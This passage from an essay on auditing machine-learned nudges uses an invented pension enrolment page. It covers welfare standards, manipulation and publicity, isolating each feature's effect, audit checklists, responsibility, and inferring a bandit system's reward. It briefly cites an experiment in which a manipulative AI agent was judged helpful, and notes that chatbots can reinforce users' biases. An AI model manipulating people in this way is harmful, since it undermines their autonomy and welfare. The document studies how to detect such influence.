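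Asking people beforehand as well would block the nudge towards adoption, but Pettigrew shows that this is not enough. He describes another person, who values life as a parent at 128 and childless life at 120 before adopting, but would value them at only 12 and 8 afterwards. This person prefers parenthood both before and after, so the nudge passes both tests, although it leads to a life that the person then values very little.

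Pettigrew's solution is to combine the values a person holds at different times. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Childless life scores 120, because the person's values stay the same if no child arrives. Parenthood now has the lower score, so the nudge rightly fails.

The same method gives an awkward result in the first case, where the person values parenthood at 8 and childless life at 12 beforehand but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for childless life. Pettigrew accepts that the government may then nudge this person to adopt, the verdict that made the original standard look wrong. The method would rule out the nudge only if the present self had more than about 97% of the weight. Pettigrew also acknowledges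 that the weights are hard to discover and that many people have never settled on any. An auditor therefore probably could not calculate such scores for real workers, but the examples show why two approving answers do not prove that a nudge did no harm.

A pension form can change how much people think it is normal to save and leave them unaware of what they missed, though it seldom changes them as deeply as having a child does. An auditor can learn more by comparing people's answers from three different times.

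| When the auditor asks | What the answer helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the worker sees the page | What she wanted without the nudge | She may have had no view, or may have lacked information |
| Afterwards, with no explanation | Whether she regrets the outcome | The nudge may have shaped her approval, and she may not know what she missed |
| Afterwards, with full disclosure | Whether her approval survives knowing how the page worked | The wording of the disclosure can steer her too |

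Satisfaction without an explanation is the easiest of these to collect, but also the weakest. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most people who talked to the manipulative agent about money found it helpful. If workers are equally content with the old and new pension pages, as Mary is with either health plan, we can't tell from their contentment which page is better for them.

Full disclosure on the pension page would mean telling a worker that software chose the amount and the position of the notice because they brought in more enrolments, and showing her the fees and the cost of her own loans. Pettigrew distinguishes between being glad of a choice and being glad of having been nudged into it, since some people would rather make their own mistakes. The auditor should ask the worker about both.

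The pattern across the three moments is more informative than any single answer. Suppose a worker came to the page intending to pay off her credit card first, enrolled anyway, said six months later that she was satisfied, and changed her mind when she learned about the fees. Her satisfaction depended on not knowing about them. To check whether the wording of the disclosure is steering the answers, the auditor can randomly assign different wordings to different workers. If their answers change with the wording, Sugden is right that those workers have no settled judgement to appeal to, and the auditor needs another standard for them.

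### Autonomy, dignity and publicity

Some objections to a nudge apply even if it makes no one worse off. Susser defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision, a definition he developed with Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. He regards the loss of autonomy as the basic harm. A person acts autonomously when she acts on reasons she recognises and endorses. Losing autonomy often reduces welfare too, because people who decide for themselves usually look after their own interests.

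A nudge can cause one of the two harms without the other. One fitness app responded to a user walking less than usual by displaying suggestions for healthy habits, one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The programme might well improve the user's sleep, but the app would still have presented an advertisement as health advice. Susser suggests that manipulation might always be wrong, even when it increases welfare, though he leaves the question open.

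Taken literally, his definition covers a great many nudges, including the order of dishes in a canteen, which few diners notice. An audit can more usefully ask whether the nudge works by keeping from people a fact they would count as a reason. The position of the fee notice probably does. The pre-selected amount is less clear, because the worker can see it but not why it is there. An auditor can answer this question without finding anyone who intended to manipulate, which matters when software chose the nudge, although legal definitions of manipulation may differ.

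Critics also object that nudges offend people's dignity by treating them as mere objects for official control. *Misconceptions about nudges* replies that nudges preserve freedom of choice, and that many of them, such as calorie labels and warnings, strengthen people's capacity to choose by teaching them something. This is a good defence of calorie labels but a poor one of the pension page, where the software moved a warning out of the way.

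Lepenies and Małecka worry that governments will use knowledge of how people behave to change what they do, without giving them reasons. They attribute one version of this concern to the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who ask how a democracy can endorse instruments that work without citizens' awareness. An auditor can check for these problems with the publicity test, by asking whether the designer could openly defend the nudge to the people it affects.

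Machine-learned nudges are prone to fail the test because the only available explanation may be that the page scored well. The pension agency could say that it shows an amount because many people gave up at an empty box. It would also have to defend the amount it chose, perhaps by showing that it suits most workers' incomes. It could hardly announce that it puts the fees below the button because more people enrol that way before reading them.

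A nudge can pass the test and still do harm, since an operator may sincerely defend a bad idea. Public approval does not show that a nudge is harmless either. Sunstein cites surveys from several countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, in which large majorities support nudges towards healthy living. But Sugden notes that people may approve because they think such nudges are good for others, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback.

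An auditor can treat autonomy and publicity as considerations to weigh against gains in welfare, or as limits that no gain can override. If they are only weighed, a large enough gain will excuse any concealment. The auditor therefore has to choose between these approaches before learning how large the gain was.

### What the auditor should write down

Before opening the data on workers' finances, the auditor should write a short, dated statement and lodge a copy with someone outside the audit. The auditor may already know the completion rates, since they do not measure welfare. For the pension page, the statement might contain these entries:

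- Standard: the page has made a worker worse off if she would have chosen differently knowing the fees and the cost of her own debts. If workers' answers change with the wording of the disclosure, the auditor will go by solvency instead, meaning whether they can keep up with their debts.
- Time horizon: the auditor will follow debts and missed payments for twelve months. Nobody can wait to observe these workers' retirement, so the statement also gives the method for estimating their retirement income and says how much a pound then counts against a pound now.
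- Whose welfare: everyone who opens the page counts, which means both the 520 in every 1,000 who enrol on the new version and the 480 who do not. The auditor will report separately on workers with expensive loans, so that other people's gains cannot hide their losses. The agency's own interest in high enrolment does not count.
- Constraints: workers must see the fees and the advice about loans before they commit themselves, and the agency must publish a defence of each feature that the software selected. No gain in enrolment or savings excuses a breach.

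Another auditor could reasonably write a different standard, perhaps putting solvency first or following workers for five years. Because the standard is written down, readers can see which parts they disagree with. The auditor may add a measure later, provided they label it as a later addition.

Under this statement, the position of the fee notice is a fault whatever the debt records show, because workers can enrol without seeing it. The pre-selected amount breaches no constraint as long as the agency can publish a defence of it, so judging that feature requires evidence about what happened to the workers.

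## Finding out what the system changed

Under the auditor's statement, the pension agency must publish a defence of each feature the software selected. Before anyone can write that defence, the auditor needs to establish how the new page differs from the old one and how much each difference added to enrolment. The officials in charge of a page like this often don't know these things themselves.

### Why officials may not know

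Managers usually approve a system based on its results, without reviewing the design it produced. At the pension agency, they might see in a monthly report that completions have risen from 40% to 52% and agree to let the software carry on. Staff approved a list of permitted changes, but that list doesn't show what the page now looks like. If the page has six blocks of text, just the permission to reorder them allows 720 arrangements, half of which put the fee notice after the enrolment button.

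If the system personalises the page, an official who opens it sees only the variant the system picks for someone on an office laptop at eleven in the morning. If the system moves the notice only for people on phones, she could check the page every week and never see the change.

The agency may also be unable to get the records. A contractor often runs the software, and the contractor's logs may be the only evidence of which page each visitor saw. The agency may have a contractual right to monthly totals but not to those logs, and the contractor may delete the logs after a few months to save space or protect privacy.

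Even with complete logs, there may be no recorded reason for any of the features and no designer to ask. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (Ganapini and Panai, 2023) distinguishes between software that arranges nudges designed by people and software that generates its own from correlations in the data. An operator can look up the predesigned nudges, but even developers may not recognise the generated ones as nudges. The pension page falls between the two, because staff approved all its parts but nobody thought of "fee notice below the button" as a nudge.

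### Whether it matters why a nudge works

It is useful to know how the page works, though an official might reply that it only matters that it does. Economists have had a similar argument about their theories. Milton Friedman claimed in 1953 that a theory is good if it makes accurate predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered in 1994 by comparing a theory to a used car. A sensible buyer asks a mechanic to look under the bonnet, even though a test drive would be enough on Friedman's reasoning. A drive on a dry afternoon is poor evidence of how the car will run in freezing weather, and someone who knows the parts can repair a fault instead of scrapping the car.

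Both of Hausman's reasons apply to machine-learned nudges. If credit card interest doubled, the advice to pay off expensive loans first would become more valuable, and a page that gains enrolments by hiding that advice would do more harm. The completion rate might stay at 52%, but someone who knew how the page worked could foresee the problem. An operator who discovers harm without knowing its cause can only withdraw the whole design or add another nudge to counteract the harm.

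Friedman's side can reasonably reply that an operator who measured people's welfare directly, and kept measuring it, could drop harmful pages without learning why they did harm. That could work where the effects show quickly. But the effects of a pension choice take years to appear, so the auditor has to forecast them, and a forecast is more reliable when the auditor knows how the page affects people's decisions.

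A Swiss electricity default shows that the remedy for a nudge can depend on why the nudge works. Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019), in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, studied a medium-sized city where a single utility offered households five contracts, from a cheap one with high emissions to an expensive green one. In 2013 the utility made a contract near the middle the default. Households could leave it by phone, e-mail, letter or online. Four years later, the researchers asked a representative set of households, in a survey, to choose among the same five contracts with no default. They compared the 1,362 responses with the contracts the households actually had.

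The default reduced emissions but led poorer households to pay more for electricity than they wanted to. Ghesla and her co-authors liken this to a hidden tax on the poor. The default also kept some environmentally minded households from choosing a greener contract. These findings rely on what people said they would choose, and some might have chosen differently if their own money had been at stake.

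If the poorer households stayed because they thought the default was official advice, the utility could explain that it was not a recommendation for them, and find out why richer households had ignored it. If the poorer households had put the decision off because they had more urgent things to deal with, an explanation would do little. The utility would do better to drop the default and give people a convenient time to choose. If the poorer households had never known that there were other contracts, the utility should tell them about the contracts and the prices.

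Ghesla and colleagues found signs of all three. People were more likely to keep the default if they were uninformed, found the choice complex, saw the default as a recommendation or said they had procrastinated. All four were more common among poorer households and those with less formal education. A utility that fixed only one of these problems would probably leave many households on the wrong contract.

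The Swiss default also supports an objection to holding software to a stricter standard. People designed the default, yet it took a survey four years later to find out why households kept it. Defaults can work through effort, implied advice or delay, and designers often use them without knowing which. If public bodies may use nudges they only partly understand, it seems unfair to require a full explanation of nudges chosen by software.

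The objection is a good reason to hold both kinds of nudge to the same standard, one that depends on how much harm a nudge could do. It is a weaker reason to leave machine-learned nudges alone. The utility knew which default it had set and when, and decades of research on defaults gave the investigators a list of likely causes to put in their survey. An operator of automated testing, by contrast, may not know what changed, and the software may be exploiting a habit that no psychologist has described. The auditor needs to know which feature has the effect and to understand it well enough to choose between remedies, which doesn't require a complete theory of the mind.

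### From a list of parts to a fair comparison

The auditor can work through the page in four steps:

1. List everything the system may alter. The list should include things that nobody thinks of as design, such as the time a message goes out or how quickly a chatbot replies. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, warn that a conversational agent can easily adjust its own speed and responses to strengthen a person's bias.
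2. Recover what the system showed to whom. For each visit, the auditor needs the time, the version of the software, the information it used about the visitor, the page it displayed, the chance it gave each alternative, and the outcome. A saved image of the page is also useful, because a notice that sits beside the button on a laptop may end up far below it on a phone.
3. Compare the winning pages with the old design. When there are thousands of winners, the auditor can count how often each feature appears in them and for which visitors. If 90% of winning pages have the notice below the button, compared with half of the pages the software could have built, the position probably helped the score.
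4. Restore the old features one at a time and measure what happens to enrolment. This step identifies causes, since a feature can be common among winners merely because it tends to appear alongside another one that does the work.

The logs alone can mislead in the last two steps, because a bandit algorithm changes each page's share of the traffic as it learns. In an invented example, a gym's old and new sign-up pages work equally well. Each page signs up 60% of its visitors in January and 40% in July. The gym has 1,000 visitors in each month, and its software shows the new page to 800 of them in January and 500 in July. In total, 680 of the 1,300 people who saw the new page joined, or 52.3%, compared with 320 of the 700 who saw the old page, or 45.7%. The new page appears to be 6.6 percentage points better only because a larger share of its visitors came in January.

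An auditor can correct for this by comparing visitors within the same month. If the software recorded the chance of each page appearing, the auditor can instead give more weight to visitors who saw a page they were unlikely to see. A new test that assigns visitors at random in fixed shares is more reliable.

For the pension page, though, a new test would deliberately send some workers to pages with the fee notice below the button, which breaches the auditor's own constraint. The software probably showed all the combinations while it was exploring, so the auditor should use those records first. If there are too few, a new test could show every worker the notice again after enrolment and let them cancel immediately. The software would record the enrolment before that screen appears.

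### What each change did to the pension page

The two changes to the pension page make four possible pages. In this invented case, their completion rates are:

| | Fee notice above the button | Fee notice below the button |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution field empty | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| Amount pre-selected | 44.4% | 52.0% |

The columns show that pre-selecting an amount raises enrolment by 4.4 percentage points when the notice is in its old place and by 4.8 points when it is moved. The rows show that moving the notice raises enrolment by 7.2 points when the field is empty and by 7.6 when it is filled in. Each change therefore works with or without the other, and moving the notice accounts for more of the rise.

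The two changes made separately add 4.4 + 7.2 = 11.6 points, while the full rise is 12.0. The remaining 0.4 points is the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both changes are present:

52.0 − 44.4 − 47.2 + 40.0 = 0.4

That is four enrolments per 1,000 visitors, and neither change alone accounts for them. An auditor who starts from the winning page and restores one old feature at a time will count them twice. Restoring the empty field lowers enrolment by 4.8 points and restoring the notice lowers it by 7.6, for a total of 12.4. The simplest fix is to average each change's two effects. Pre-selection then accounts for 4.6 points and the moved notice for 7.4, which add up to 12.0.

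An interaction this small should not affect the verdict, and even its sign depends on whether the effects are added or multiplied. Pre-selection multiplies the old completion rate by 1.11 and the moved notice multiplies it by 1.18, so together they should give 40.0% × 1.11 × 1.18, or about 52.4%. By this calculation, the two changes together do slightly less than expected.

Chance could also produce an interaction of this size. With 10,000 visitors on each page, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about 1 point either way for each average effect and about 2 points for the interaction. The auditor could be confident that both changes raise enrolment, but could not tell whether the interaction is real. The agency would need almost half a million visitors per page to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an interaction of 0.4 points.

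On other pages, the interaction can be the main finding. Imagine a ticket site that sells to 5% of visitors with a plain page, and to 8% if it adds a countdown clock, a line saying "only a few left", or both. If the system chose the page with both, removing either feature leaves sales at 8%, because the other still creates urgency. An auditor who only restored features one at a time would conclude that both were harmless. The auditor could catch this mistake by also testing the page with neither feature, which here is the old design.

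Testing every combination of two changes takes four pages, but ten changes would take 1,024. With that many, the auditor can instead restore half of the old features, see whether the score drops, and then split whichever half affects it. This works well if only a few features have much effect, but it can miss a pair like the clock and the "few left" line if they end up in different halves.

The table shows which changes raised enrolment but not why. Workers may never reach the moved notice, or they may see it and assume from its position that it is unimportant. Records of how far people scrolled could help separate these explanations. The agency could investigate the pre-selected amount by adding the words "This is an example, not advice" for a random half of visitors. If enrolment among them fell back towards the rate with an empty field, workers had probably been treating the amount as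 a recommendation, and the agency would need to choose an amount it was prepared to recommend. If enrolment stayed high, the amount was more likely saving people effort, and a simple savings calculator might help them as much without suggesting a figure.

Pre-selection affects enrolment less than the moved notice does, but it may do more harm because it can also change how much the other enrollees save. To compare the harm, the auditor has to measure how each of the four pages affects workers' welfare.

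### Question lists for operators

Several researchers have published lists of questions that operators and auditors can use to look for problems like these. Most would uncover something useful at the pension agency, but none would be enough alone.

Ganapini and Panai offer the most detailed questions about the nudges themselves. They ask whether the company has a shared definition of a nudge, keeps a catalogue of the nudges its staff designed, and has trained developers to recognise them. They also ask whether the system creates nudges for each user in real time, and whether anyone has looked for unintended nudges created by combining intended ones. That last question fits the pension page well. For most questions, they also list the evidence an auditor should request, such as code or an internal manual. However, the list covers only children and teenagers using social media and video games,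 and they acknowledge that it still needs testing in practice.

Their questions about how a company traces anomalies, how often it looks for them, and whether it analyses subgroups and outliers would probably not reveal the problem. On the pension page, the harmful behaviour is typical. A worker with an expensive loan who enrols in two minutes looks like every other satisfied customer, and the agency expected enrolment to rise. The agency could also answer "yes" when asked whether it had set indicators for how well its nudges perform, because it tracks the completion rate.

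Nallur and colleagues arrange their questions by project stage: gathering requirements, design and deployment. Their running example is an imaginary digital wallet that recommends financial products. Its developers would ask whose interests it affects (including those of the user's dependants), where it nudges, and which bias each nudge targets. The pension agency would struggle with the last question, because nobody there chose a bias to target. If it answered "none", the auditor might wrongly conclude that there was no nudge. "We don't know" would be more accurate, and should lead to the feature-by-feature test.

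Their questions about deployment suit pensions better. They cover which values suffer when feedback is slow or indirect, and how quickly feedback gets back along the chain to the designers. If workers fall behind on their loans six months after enrolling, their lenders will know before the agency does. Nallur and his co-authors also accept that when a system keeps adapting, its designer may not be able to analyse the possible harms systematically in advance. So an operator should ask the questions again after the software has settled on a page, when there are specific features to examine.

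A sludge audit examines the page from the user's side. Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want, such as a long form or a cancellation process with many steps. Sunstein proposes regular audits in *Sludge Audits*. Mills (2024) reports in *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits* that auditors have used the method in gambling, health care, public administration, online retail and finance, and that public bodies, including a behavioural unit in New South Wales, have called for wider use. A team at the OECD has also called for wider use.

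At the pension agency, a sludge audit could give the wrong answer. The new page has less friction than the old one, with one fewer field to fill in and less to read before the button. An auditor who counted only obstacles to enrolment would score it as an improvement. But the fee notice was a useful obstacle for workers with expensive loans, because it made them stop and think.

Behavioural audits, which Mills proposes as a broader tool for regulators, would do better here. They also look for shortcuts that make a potentially harmful choice too easy, such as a pre-selected amount. The auditor can use the service like an ordinary customer and note what stands out, or work through a fixed checklist. The first method adapts better to unfamiliar designs, but auditors may reach different conclusions. In *Dark patterns and sludge audits*, Mills, Whittle and colleagues (2023) examined 14 large online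 services, and their two audit reports were inconsistent for some of them. A checklist makes results easier to compare, but it can miss differences between the pages a personalised system shows different auditors.

Regulators have suggested recruiting consumers as digital "mystery shoppers" to learn more about what people ordinarily experience. Their screen recordings might show that people on phones see a different pension page from people on laptops. But the recordings would not show the old page or how many enrolments moving the notice had brought in, so the auditor would still need the logs and the test.

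An operator could combine the most useful parts of these lists by cataloguing everything the software may alter, searching for unintended combinations, checking for slow feedback, and looking for shortcuts as well as obstacles. The auditor should ask for evidence on each item, because an agency can truthfully say it has a review procedure even if the procedure has never found anything.

### Responsibility for a feature nobody chose

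Once the auditor has shown that the software moved the fee notice, people will want to know who is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator answers for a machine's actions. But the operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour, so Matthias concludes that it would be wrong to hold the operator morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

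Mills, writing about a paper he co-wrote with Henrik Skaug Sætra, calls this gap an illusion created by a "veil of complexity". He compares the operator to a driver who runs a red light because the brakes have failed. The driver may be at fault for not having the car serviced, or the manufacturer may have overlooked a defect, but Mills thinks "just dumb bad luck" may be the worst answer. The people who run Facebook's feed may not know why it shows a user one post instead of another, but they still control the software and chose to use it.

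The disagreement is about what someone must be able to predict before they can be responsible. Matthias has a point about the specific page. Nobody at the pension agency could have known that the software would choose this combination of amount and layout, so it would be unfair to treat the staff as if they had hidden the fees on purpose. But they could have foreseen the general risk, because they let the software move a warning that discouraged some people from enrolling, and they scored the software only on enrolments. They are therefore still responsible for the result, even though they couldn't have predicted its exact form.

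The case against the agency also gets stronger over time. On the first day, the staff had made a careless decision about what the software could change. After a month, they could have opened the winning page and noticed where the fees were. If they kept the page after the auditor reported the 7.4 points, they would be choosing it themselves and could no longer use Matthias's argument as a defense.

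Responsibility can still be hard to assign when several organisations are involved. The agency set the target, a contractor built the software, and a manager who has since left approved the list of permitted changes. Each can point out that the others made the harm possible. The auditor can help by recording who approved the target, who allowed the fee notice to move, who was supposed to review the winning page and who had the power to stop it. If nobody was assigned one of those tasks, the agency's leaders are responsible for leaving it undone.

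## Working out what the system is aiming at

The auditor has to establish what the pension system's target is before recording who approved it. Staff say the software scores one point for each completed enrolment, but they may be repeating what the contractor said two years ago, before somebody changed a setting. The auditor can check their account against the agency's records and then against the software's behaviour.

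### Documents, dashboards and data fields

In Kasy's view, to hold an algorithm to account, people mainly need to know its objective, the actions it can choose from and possibly the data it uses. They do not need to understand its mechanics. The auditor can get the actions from the list of permitted changes, but still needs the objective and the data.

The best evidence of the objective is the code or settings file that ran on the live page. It should define the reward, the number the software receives after each visit. An archived copy may be a different version from the one under audit. Names in the code can also be misleading, since a field called "success" might record a completed enrolment, a click on the button or the loading of a confirmation page. To find out which, the auditor can make a few trial enrolments, abandon some halfway, and see which ones are recorded as successes.

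Sometimes the reward is itself a prediction. A shop's software might score each visit by the customer's "expected lifetime value", a figure that another model produces. The settings file then names the target but doesn't show what raises it, so the auditor has to examine the other model too.

The list of data fields that the software receives can rule out some targets, because an outcome missing from the data cannot guide the software unless it is correlated with one that is included. Suppose the agency records withdrawals from the scheme in a payroll database with no link to the software, and engineers have set the software to deduct points for very fast form completions in order to screen out bots. If workers who rush through the form withdraw more often, the software will tend to favour pages with fewer withdrawals, even though it has no record of them.

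Staff can also bring an outcome into the selection by hand, for example when a manager sees withdrawals on a dashboard and deletes the pages that produce most of them. Dashboards are therefore evidence about the human part of the selection, as are contracts and bonuses. A contractor who earns a fee for every enrolment, and repays nothing when a worker withdraws, has a reason to choose settings that favour enrolment, and so does a manager whose bonus depends on the completion rate. But incentives show only what people had reason to want. If they conflict with the code that ran, the auditor should take the software's target from the code and report the conflict.

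### Fifty conflicting pairs

The simplest behavioural test is to compare pages that two possible targets would rank differently. In the invented pension case, workers can withdraw after enrolling, and the agency counts withdrawals within 90 days. The auditor wants to know whether the software gives any weight to avoiding them. Either target would favour a page that did better on both measures, so the auditor takes 50 pairs of variants in which one had more enrolments per 1,000 visitors and the other had fewer withdrawals. In 46 pairs, the software sent more traffic to the variant with more enrolments.

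If the software had tossed a coin for each pair, a result of 46 or more would come up about once in 4.5 billion attempts. That figure assumes the pairs are independent, and they probably are not. If the two pages in 40 of the pairs differ only in the position of the fee notice, the test is closer to one observation repeated 40 times.

The result supports a modest conclusion, that the software gives more weight to enrolments, or to something that rises with them, than to avoiding withdrawals. This fits what the staff said, but other explanations remain:

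- Correlated features: pages with more enrolments probably also get more clicks on the button, so software that scored clicks would have made much the same choices.
- Exploration: the software may still have been learning about the pages. Withdrawals take up to 90 days to appear, so software that does count them would seem to ignore them for its first three months. The auditor should use traffic from after that period.
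- Hard constraints: the software may have a rule never to show a page from which more than 8% of enrollees withdraw. If every page in the test was below that limit, withdrawals would have had no influence on these choices but could still affect later ones.
- Unequal gaps: the differences in enrolment may have been large and the differences in withdrawals small. A page with 30 more enrolments and 5 more withdrawals leaves 25 more workers in the scheme, so software that scored lasting enrolments would choose it too.

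The auditor can check the gaps at once by splitting the pairs according to which gap is larger. Suppose the enrolment gap is larger in 38 of the 50 pairs. Software that scored enrolments and software that scored enrolments minus withdrawals would make the same choices there, so these pairs cannot show which target the software has. In the other 12 pairs, the withdrawal gap is larger and the two targets favour different pages. If the software chose the page with more enrolments in 36 of the 38 and in 10 of the 12, the evidence still favours plain enrolments. Random choice would produce 10 or more out of 12 about 2% of the time, and software aiming at lasting enrolments should do so less often. But this evidence is much weaker than the overall count of 46 out of 50 suggests.

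### Estimating the weights

Splitting the pairs ignores how large each gap is. A choice model uses the sizes as well. It assigns a weight to each outcome and finds the weights that best explain which variants the system favoured. In a common version, the probability that the software favours page A over page B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), with *d* = *aE* − *bW*

Here *E* is the number of extra enrolments that page A brings per 1,000 visitors, and *W* is the number of extra withdrawals. *a* is the weight on gaining an enrolment, and *b* is the weight on avoiding a withdrawal. If the two pages score equally, *d* is zero and the probability is 50%.

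The table compares two possible sets of weights on two invented pairs of pages. In both pairs, page A has more enrolments and more withdrawals than page B.

| Page A compared with page B | Probability of favouring A if *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1 | Probability of favouring A if *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 more enrolments, 20 more withdrawals | 73% | 94% |
| 10 more enrolments, 20 more withdrawals | 27% | 69% |

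If the software favoured page A both times, the equal weights gave that result a probability of about 20% (0.73 × 0.27), compared with 65% for the unequal weights, so the unequal weights explain it better. A computer can try many combinations of weights on all 50 pairs and keep the one that makes the actual choices most probable. The ratio of the weights is easier to interpret than either weight alone. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.01, one more enrolment counts as much as ten more withdrawals.

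Kasy describes similar reasoning about governments. The policies a society chooses imply a weight on each person's welfare, and those weights indicate whose interests have power. In both cases, the weights summarise choices and need not match anyone's intentions. A choice model also covers only the outcomes the auditor includes. If the software scores clicks but the auditor leaves them out, the model will wrongly attribute their influence to enrolments.

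### Inferring a reward from a series of actions

The pension software treats each visit as a separate case. A system that sends people reminders over several weeks is harder to analyse, because today's message affects how they respond to tomorrow's. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with such cases by inferring a reward from a series of actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out early methods for it. In outline, the auditor would:

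1. Record each situation the system faced, the actions open to it and the one it took.
2. Assume a rule that links rewards to actions, for example that the system usually takes the action with the highest expected total reward.
3. Propose a reward, such as one point per enrolment, and work out how a system pursuing it would have acted.
4. Compare those actions with the record, adjust the reward and repeat until they match closely.
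5. Check the result on actions left out of the earlier steps.

Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, so the search is again for a set of weights. They had in mind tasks like driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim off against another. Kasy points out that the method can adjust the weights on measured outcomes but cannot identify outcomes that nobody measures.

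Many of these methods assume that the system already acts optimally. A bandit algorithm doesn't at first, and its early choices give the auditor extra information. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that how a bandit phases out the weaker options can reveal how much worse they scored, but once it has settled on the best option, its choices reveal nothing more about the others. Counting how often it chose each option is enough to rank them but not to measure the gaps between their scores accurately. Halving the smallest error that any method can achieve takes about four times as many showings of the weaker option. Software that shows pages at random for a fixed period and then commits to the winner reveals even less, because its choices during that period would be the same whatever the scores were.

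Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, work backwards from how often a bandit chooses each option to the gaps it has estimated between them. In the invented library's test of two renewal reminders, the software sent each wording to a share of readers equal to its probability of being better. In the second batch, 160 of 200 readers got wording B, so that probability was about 80%, which on a bell curve corresponds to a lead of 0.84 standard deviations. An auditor who knows that the standard deviation was about 6 percentage points can work out, without using any renewal figures, that the software's estimated lead was 0.84 × 6, or about 5 points. The renewal rates in the first batch, 25% and 20%, were also 5 points apart, which is evidence that the software was scoring renewals.

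This method stops working once the traffic has settled on one option. If wording B gets 99.9% of the traffic, the implied lead is 3.1 standard deviations, and at 99.99% it is 3.7. But in a batch of 200 readers, either share would usually result in everyone getting wording B, so the auditor couldn't tell them apart. The auditor should therefore ask for logs from the weeks when the software was still learning. Even then, the method recovers only the software's estimates, which may be wrong about the readers. Petriconi and colleagues have tested it only on simulated data. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to inferring a bandit's rewards than to designing better bandits.

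### Many targets fit the same behaviour

Even a complete record of a system's actions usually fits many different rewards, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward that stays the same whatever the system does, which makes any behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no number of experiments can rule this out. An auditor can dismiss it by common sense, since nobody would buy such software, but other rewards that fit the record are more plausible.

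Suppose an app that sends messages to its users could have either of two targets. The first gives it a point for each day that a user is active. The second gives it 10 points when a lapsed user returns, takes away 10 when an active user lapses, and gives nothing for days without a change. A point tomorrow counts as 0.9 of a point today. Under the first target, a user who returns for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points. Under the second, the same user is worth 10 points on the day of return. The two targets lead to identical behaviour in every situation, so the message logs cannot show which one the app has.

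In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out how much about a system's rewards remains unknown to an observer who knows its behaviour perfectly. They study systems that choose better actions more often but sometimes try the others. If such a system faces three situations with four possible actions in each, there are 12 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four actions must add up to 100%, so each situation supplies only three independent numbers, or nine in total. That leaves three numbers that the observer can set to any values and still find rewards that fit the behaviour.

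Errors in the assumed link between rewards and actions cause further trouble. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines a standard model in which better actions are more likely. In that model, misjudging how strongly the system favours better actions is the only error that still guarantees a correct ranking of possible behaviours. An observer who is wrong about how far ahead the system looks, for example, can infer a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The paper is mainly about inferring what people want, where any simple model of behaviour is wrong to some extent. An auditor of software is better placed, because the contractor can often say which algorithm the system uses and how far ahead it looks.

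### Experiments that separate rival targets

Two targets that fit the same behaviour under one set of conditions may lead to different behaviour under another. If the messaging app's software counted tomorrow's points at half of today's, a returning user would be worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 points, under the daily target but still 10 under the other. Suppose sending a voucher deducts 5 points and brings a lapsed user back for good. Software with either target would send it at the original value of 0.9, but only software with the second target would send it at 0.5. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for the systems they study, showing that observing behaviour under the same reward at two such values, or in sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

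*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this idea by letting the observer choose the conditions, with the aim of learning the reward from as few demonstrations as possible. The approach suits cases where the conditions are easy to change. An auditor with a test copy of the pension software can change them by setting how simulated visitors respond, so no real worker has to see a page with the fee notice below the button.

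| Rival explanation | What the auditor does in the test copy | If the software scores enrolments | If the rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scores clicks | Gives page A more clicks and page B more completed enrolments | Traffic moves to B | Traffic moves to A |
| It was still exploring | Keeps visitors' responses the same and runs it for longer | The page with more enrolments extends its lead | The lead shrinks or reverses |
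| It has a limit on withdrawals | Raises withdrawals on the leading page in small steps | Traffic stays the same | Traffic to that page stops suddenly at some point |
| It scores enrolments minus withdrawals | Gives page A 10 more enrolments and 20 more withdrawals per 1,000 visitors | Traffic moves to A | Traffic moves to B |

The auditor should first check that the copy makes the same choices as the live system when given the same records. Each test should be repeated, because a bandit's choices are partly random, and should run long enough for the copy to receive the simulated withdrawals. The tests can distinguish only between targets that the auditor has thought of. If the software scores something else that rises and falls with enrolments in every test, the auditor will misidentify the target.

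### Whether the effects are enough

An auditor could reasonably measure what happens to workers without working out the software's target. A page that leaves people in debt is harmful whatever that target was, and a year spent inferring it could have been spent studying workers' finances. Kasy also wants evaluations of automated systems to focus on how they affect people's welfare. Measuring the effects is probably enough for a page that will never change again.

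The pension software keeps changing its page, so by the time the auditor has twelve months of debt records, workers may be using a different version. Knowing what the software is aiming at helps the auditor predict what it will do next. Cao and colleagues make this point about changed environments in general. They trace it to the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that a model fitted to people's past behaviour can fail when policy changes, because their decision rules change too.

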